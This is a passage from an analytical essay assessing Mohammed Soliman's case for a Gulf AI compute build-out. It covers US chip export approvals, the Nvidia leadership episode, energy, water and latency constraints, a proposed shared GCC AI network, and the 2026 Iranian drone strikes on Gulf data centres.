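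Soliman then argues that Europe should have become the regional base for compute but failed to, so the Gulf has taken its place. That may explain why the Gulf deserves the chips, but it does not increase the supply. He expects the Gulf to be in the "single-digit-million-chip range" for several years. Even one million chips is about fourteen times the most that Washington approved in November 2025, and if supply is fixed, other buyers would have to receive fewer.

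The same report supports a better defence, since it describes American data centres as already short of electricity. If chips would otherwise sit unused in Virginia waiting for power, the United States loses very little by sending them to Abu Dhabi. The critics' objection is strongest where power is available but chips are scarce. Soliman asserts both shortages without saying which is likely to limit data centres first, and the answer probably varies from year to year.

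To solve this problem, he wants Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, to build more factories, possibly including one in the Gulf. He also wants the United States to bring more of the chip supply chain home. More factories would help, but they take years to build, and he gives no date, cost or evidence that TSMC is interested. A Gulf plant would also put another sensitive technology in the region before the United States had decided how to protect the chips it was already sending there.

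The usual worries about China are that someone will ship the chips there or that Chinese users will access them remotely. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* takes these risks seriously but argues that they have obscured an opportunity to tie the Gulf more closely to American technology, a view close to Soliman's. His conditions on end users and location are the right kind of answer, and in principle they could cover remote access too, but he does not explain how anyone would verify them. A country's status as a US partner may also help less than he hopes. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which is based in Singapore, a partner close enough to have signed the San Francisco Declaration.

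Soliman's answer to concerns about foreign control is weaker. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building the cluster that OpenAI will use. Soliman relies on mutual need and the Gulf's "clear preference" for American technology, but he has also said that the UAE will keep pursuing its own interests. Washington would have some leverage in a dispute because it could refuse to sell the next generation of chips, but it could not easily recover those already installed.

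### Deliveries and the Nvidia crisis

There appears to be no public count of how many chips G42 and Humain had received by the end of November 2026. The available figures cover plans and building work. According to the Atlantic Council, by April 2026 G42 had poured 100,000 cubic metres of concrete in Abu Dhabi and Humain had broken ground in Riyadh. On 18 November, Hancock still wrote that Nvidia would supply chips to Stargate UAE, which is weak evidence that the site did not yet have all its chips.

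Humain's October 2026 plan was to install 27,000 GPUs in several phases from the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployments from mid-2027. That number is within the 35,000 that Washington had approved almost a year earlier and less than 5% of the 600,000 that Humain said it wanted. Either the approved chips were slow to arrive or Humain was slow to build facilities to house them. The delivery timeline that Soliman requests would help only with slow chip deliveries.

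In October, an Nvidia executive said the company's AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed" despite the conflict with Iran (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). On 12 November, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) warned of significant consequences for a region whose governments had built their technology plans around access to Nvidia's chips.

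Soliman was calmer, telling Hancock that the relationship with Nvidia was "pretty solid and institutional at this point" because the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. But he thought losing Huang as the main driver would "take something off the table". Winter-Levy, his opponent in the offshoring dispute, largely agreed. He assumed Nvidia would honour its Gulf contracts, with more attention to compliance and fewer splashy announcements.

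Huang returned within two weeks, after Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board said input from the US government had made it confident that he was no risk to national security, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. On 30 November the company announced a major expansion in the Middle East, but the new plan is for 200,000 chips in Israel, not the Gulf. The next day Huang appeared before members of two House committees. He said he did not believe he had shared confidential information with the woman, who used to run Megaspeed, according to Al-Monitor's *Nvidia CEO faces US congress as chipmaker expands in Middle East* (2026).

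His return settles who runs Nvidia, but new US legislation is a larger risk to the Gulf's chip supply. The scandal strengthened the push for several chip-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass them, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. Hancock notes that Congress has limited direct power over licences, which the executive branch controls. A new law could still change what the executive may approve, and the agreements between governments that Soliman relies on would not necessarily protect the Gulf.

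Trump added a second uncertainty on 20 November, when he said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. Rainey (2026) points out in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that the threat followed midterm elections in which voters showed considerable hostility to data centres at home. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) counts $153 billion of planned projects in the region that now carry more policy risk.

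Soliman does not appear to have commented on the tax. It would weaken his argument more than Huang's resignation did, because he wants American cloud companies to expand through the Gulf, and those companies would pay it. G42 and Humain might avoid the tax because they are not American, and *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that the uncertainty could give the region's own technology companies an advantage. The critics would not get what they wanted either, since the one project that Trump said he would stop was a data centre in Finland, which is on the list of allies they preferred to the Gulf.

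## Energy, a shared Gulf network and the Iranian strikes on data centres

Washington decides how many chips the Gulf can buy, but Soliman also has to show that the Gulf is a sensible place to run them. He cites its cheap energy, state money and proximity to users in South Asia and East Africa. That case became harder to make on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drone attacks damaged three Amazon data centres in the region.

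### Energy and water

Soliman predicts in the 2026 primer that energy will hold AI back more than chips will. The Gulf has plenty of energy. According to his December 2025 report, the six GCC states hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas reserves and a third of its crude oil, and in 2023 they generated 755.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The UAE has a 5.3 GW nuclear plant at Barakah, and the International Energy Agency expects the region to add 40 GW of renewable capacity by 2028.

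Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 GW of AI compute. At full load all year, it would use 70 to 88 TWh, or 9% to 12% of what the whole GCC generated in 2023. This is a lot for one industry but looks manageable for countries with their own gas. The strain would be greater locally. The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could use nearly all the output of the Barakah nuclear plant, which already supplies a large part of the UAE's electricity. Although the power is cheap to produce, it also costs a Gulf state the revenue it could have earned by exporting the gas.

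The plans are smaller in global terms than Soliman's language suggests. In the December report, he says the Gulf could account for 5% to 10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. In his primer, he puts the worldwide build-out at 200 to 300 GW in five years. Even if the Gulf finished all 8 to 10 GW planned in that time, its share would be 3% to 5%.

Water is a harder problem. Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and many use water to carry it away. Soliman reports that Saudi data centres consumed 15 billion litres in a year, which would supply about 160,000 people at 250 litres per person per day. The kingdom had about a third of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity running in the spring of 2025. If water use grew in line with capacity, data centres would use about 300 billion litres a year at Humain's target of 6.6 GW, enough for more than three million people.

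Soliman's remedies include rules that make operators recycle water in closed loops, synthetic coolants piped directly to the chips, and more desalination. He concedes that all of them have high up-front costs and that there is little time to install them, but says industry insiders are optimistic. The remedies could well work, since new centres need not use as much water as old ones. Desalination takes energy, though, and so can closed-loop cooling in a hot climate, so the remedies would use some of the Gulf's surplus power and make its cheap electricity slightly more expensive. *From Oil to AI*, a commentary listed on the Middle East Institute's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, is more pessimistic and treats severe water scarcity as a critical constraint on the region's plans.

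### Capital and latency

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, puts the cost of a gigawatt of compute at $30 billion to $50 billion. The Gulf's 8 to 10 GW would therefore cost $240 billion to $500 billion. The big American cloud companies spend comparable sums on data centres, so he overstates the case when he says no other class of investor is investing on that scale. He is more convincing when he says that state funds can wait decades for a return, whereas the cloud companies answer to shareholders every quarter.

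His argument from geography is about *latency*, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. He gives a round trip of 25 to 40 milliseconds between the Gulf and users in South Asia, against 150 to 200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. These figures are plausible. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to travel the roughly 2,000 kilometres from the Gulf to Mumbai and back. A round trip between Virginia and Mumbai, 13,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 130 milliseconds. Cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, which accounts for the rest.

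Whether the difference matters is much less clear. A Gulf site saves an Indian user between 110 and 175 milliseconds. If a model takes five seconds to write its answer, the saving is 2% to 4% of the wait, and few people would notice. For most chatbots, most of the delay comes from the model, though Soliman calls the saving the difference between a service that "feels instant and one that does not". It matters more in spoken conversation, where a pause of a fifth of a second can feel awkward, and in automated systems that have to react immediately.

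If latency did matter that much, the best place for data centres serving Mumbai would be Mumbai itself, and India has already deployed about 38,000 GPU-equivalents, according to Soliman's own December report. He also says that no data centre in Frankfurt could serve the eastern Mediterranean fast enough, yet Frankfurt is about 2,700 kilometres from Alexandria and Abu Dhabi is about 2,500. Power and money are better reasons to build in the Gulf than geography, which gives it a modest advantage over Virginia and almost none over its nearer competitors.

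### The GCC AI stack

Soliman proposes that the six Gulf states build a shared network, a "GCC AI stack", in stages instead of six separate systems. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would first build national capacity as fast as they can, without waiting for all six to agree. The members would then connect what they had built, so that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar could use it too. He cites Europe as a warning because its 27 governments duplicate one another's projects. He expects six governments with large state funds to coordinate more easily.

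Soliman accepts that political divisions are an obstacle but thinks the trend is favourable, because Gulf states began to discuss joint air defence after the 2025 attack on Doha. The states' record of cooperation is mixed, since Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021. A shared computing network would give each member a new way to hurt the others in such a dispute.

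Soliman would build on the GCC Interconnection Authority, which links the members' power grids so that they can share electricity in a blackout. He wants to use the link for AI every day as well as in emergencies. It can carry at most 1.2 GW, less than a quarter of the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. It could supply the first 1 GW cluster there, but with little left for anyone else. The authority is adding connections to Iraq and Egypt and plans one to Oman, but Soliman gives no figure for how much larger the link would have to be.

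The members also have similar climates and time zones at most an hour apart, so air conditioning strains their grids at about the same time. A neighbour would often have the least power to spare when a data centre needed it most. It would usually make more sense to send data between countries than electricity.

Soliman's second proposal does this by pooling computing power from public and private data centres across the region. He takes the idea from China, which has been building a national network of this kind since 2024. As an example, he suggests a language model in Arabic and English. Each state would contribute compute, with most of the initial training in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Each country would store its own data but let the others use it, and government agencies would share the finished service.

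However, China has one government to run its network and does not need American permission to decide who uses which chips. A Gulf pool would combine G42's chips, which no longer need licences, with Humain's, which do. It would also open both to users in four other countries, and the US government would want to know who those users were.

The Gulf states have also already built several models of the kind he describes. The UAE has Jais and Falcon Arabic, Humain has ALLaM, and a Qatari institute has developed Fanar. Soliman could cite this as the duplication he wants to end. But it also suggests that each government wants its own model, and the incentive to share may weaken further once each has paid for its own data centres. His sequence starts construction quickly but leaves the hardest negotiation until the members need each other least.

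Common data rules look more achievable. The six states have different laws on sending data across borders, and Soliman wants a single framework for companies that use the network. If that framework let a Kuwaiti hospital send its records across the border, the hospital could rent computing power in Riyadh without anyone building a new power line or data centre.

He also proposes a GCC AI Investment Fund to pay for region-wide projects. He models it on the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a fund that MGX started with Microsoft and others and that Kuwait's state fund later joined. A new fund might help Bahrain and Oman, though the larger members are not divided by a lack of money. His other recommendations are AI teaching in schools, laboratories in every Gulf capital, support for open-source models, and schemes that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

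Soliman writes in the primer that Oman has chosen to specialise in chip design, testing and materials instead of gigawatt-scale data centres. That could complement its neighbours' plans, but for now the "GCC stack" is mostly a Saudi, Emirati and Qatari project.

### The strikes of March 2026

Soliman published the primer on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by attacking the Gulf states. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was also hit, though according to Georgia Tech it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it. No country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before.

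Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so customers can keep working when one zone fails. Two of the UAE region's three zones failed. The design protects against a fire or power cut in one place, but much less against attacks on several places on the same morning.

The Iranian strikes cast doubt on Soliman's claim in the primer that the United States benefits from Gulf compute "without needing to defend it" as it once defended oil. He had acknowledged that an enemy could hit data centres, but argued that they are easier to replace than oilfields because operators can copy data and move work elsewhere. He added that the Gulf's planned 8 to 10 GW would be spread over many sites, grids and operators. In his view, an attack would therefore be costly but would not cause anything like an oil shock.

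That is partly right, since an outage in the UAE did not stop Amazon's business in the rest of the world. But at least half the planned capacity is on a single site, the Abu Dhabi campus. Moving work also requires spare chips elsewhere, and Soliman assumes throughout that compute is scarce. Redirecting users' requests to another city is easier than moving a training run that needs thousands of chips in one place.

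In his May article, Soliman wants defence arrangements, either with the United States or among the Gulf states, that protect data centres "with the same priority as energy facilities". This comes close to the obligation that the primer said Washington could avoid, but the article does not mention the change. He also advises against concentrating gigawatts in "a single target-rich cluster", a description that fits the Abu Dhabi campus. He cites the campus as a sign of the Gulf's ambition and does not say whether its builders should break it up.

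Soliman sets out two ways to defend the sites but does not choose between them. Gulf states could put dedicated air defences around each cluster, along with earth banks, hardened buildings and cleared ground. Or they could rely on the national systems that protect cities and bases, which he thinks could cost more and leave gaps.

Soliman is encouraged by how the existing defences performed. By his figures, 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched up to 6 May reached a target. If every weapon that failed to hit counts as intercepted, the defences stopped about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones. He concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible at present".

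A national average interception rate is a poor guide to how well one building is protected against a concentrated attack. If defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all 20 drones aimed at one site is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves the attacker a 64% chance of at least one hit.

| Drones aimed at one site | Chance of at least one hit if defenders stop 95% | If they stop 99% |
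|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Treating each interception as independent is a simplification. A large salvo can overwhelm the defenders and make the odds worse, while a well-defended site might do better than the national average. One drone would not destroy a gigawatt campus, but Iran launched more than 5,000 in about ten weeks, and 20 would be a small share of that. On these figures, Soliman's dedicated defences look better than the national option, and his advice to spread sites out looks more important than his confidence in interception.

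### Investors, insurers and the cost of alignment

Critics of the build-out doubt that private investors will join the Gulf governments in funding projects in a war zone. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* points out that foreign investors had considered the Gulf unusually stable and that the attacks ended that assumption. Companies now need war-risk insurance, and their boards have to approve roughly ten-year commitments in a region where fighting could resume at any time. Atalan, in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, argues that capital and scale are no longer enough because large AI projects are now inside a regional battlespace.

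A more uncomfortable criticism for Soliman is that alignment with the United States helped make the data centres targets. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned investment in the centres into a loyalty test and then gave them a military use. Alhurra reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps later declared American technology companies' facilities in the Gulf "legitimate military targets".

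Military use of a data centre affects whether a strike on it is lawful, as well as Iran's motives for attacking. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that an enemy may lawfully target a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes, including those supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract. The status of the Gulf sites remains unsettled because companies seldom disclose which buildings are used for military work. Soliman accepts that the legal status of centres with both civilian and military users is unclear.

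The critics are probably right that American ownership made Amazon's buildings more attractive to Iran. But Iran also struck ports, airports and energy plants, so the Gulf states would have come under attack without any AI deals. Soliman thinks Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the region's post-oil economy. Even if he is right, American technology makes the target more valuable, a drawback of alignment that the primer left out.

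Soliman responds to worries about investors by saying that most of the money comes from states. Gulf governments often fund projects so that American cloud companies carry less of the risk, and he says officials have told him they will not slow down. He acknowledges that the companies are quieter and that some are waiting to see how the war ends. His best example of outside money is Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, which has confirmed its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's state fund. At a June panel in Washington, he said the war would lead to talks about security but would not change Gulf plans (Combs, 2026).

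State money solves only part of the problem. It can pay for a building that no bank would finance, but customers who need a service to stay online still care about outages. Soliman wants planners to include the cost of security from the start and concedes that projects which make no financial sense will not go ahead. He does not estimate that cost or discuss insurance. The Washington Institute finds that instability has made operating more expensive but has not driven companies away, which seems a fair summary of the evidence so far.

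Soliman also cites other countries that built industries under threat. Ukraine expanded its defence industry during the Russian invasion, South Korea industrialised after the United States announced troop withdrawals in 1969, and Taiwan became the centre of advanced chipmaking despite Chinese threats. These cases show that governments can persist under threat. They are weaker evidence that foreign companies will, because a company such as Amazon, unlike a country, can move somewhere safer. South Korea and Taiwan also depended heavily on American military support, so they do not suggest that Washington can benefit without helping with the defence.

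In July, Soliman (2026) returned to the subject of Ukraine in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, an article for Foreign Policy. He disputes the view that operators should move AI work out of the Gulf because nobody knows how to run such infrastructure in contested territory. He argues that Ukraine has already shown how, and that the Gulf should follow its example. He adds that Iranian attacks might raise energy costs but leave the Gulf's energy advantage unmatched. Ukraine's experience is relevant, but part of Kyiv's response was to copy government records to servers abroad. The UAE could sensibly protect its hospital records this way, but a country that wants to sell computing power cannot do so by sending the work to someone else's data centres.

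The Middle East Institute has also published Soliman's *Gulf AI: The War as a Catalyst for Deepening Regional-US Strategic Tech Cooperation*. He opens by accepting that data centres "have now become targets in inter-state wars".

Other researchers share his view that the Gulf remains competitive, including Alexander (2026), who reached that conclusion in April in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. However, the war has affected the physical links on which those advantages depend. According to DW, hardware arrived late because first Iran and then the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, and there is new concern about the undersea cables that connect Gulf data centres to their customers.

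### Construction by late 2026

The projects have survived, but most of the planned capacity has not been built. Builders kept working on Stargate UAE through the strikes, according to TechRound. In July, as fighting picked up again, Alhurra found no sign that technology investors were retreating on a large scale. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes how, by September, American companies were considering moving some of their computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE were competing to host it.

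No public total appears to exist for the capacity under construction. The clearest items are the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster and Humain's installation of up to 84 MW with Nvidia. Together they come to about 1.1 GW, or 11% to 14% of the 8 to 10 GW that Soliman counts. The true share could be higher, since Humain and Qatar have other projects, or lower, since G42 is building the 1 GW cluster in stages. Soliman's primer also includes a much more cautious forecast of 3.3 GW by 2030 for all data centres in the GCC, including those not used for AI.
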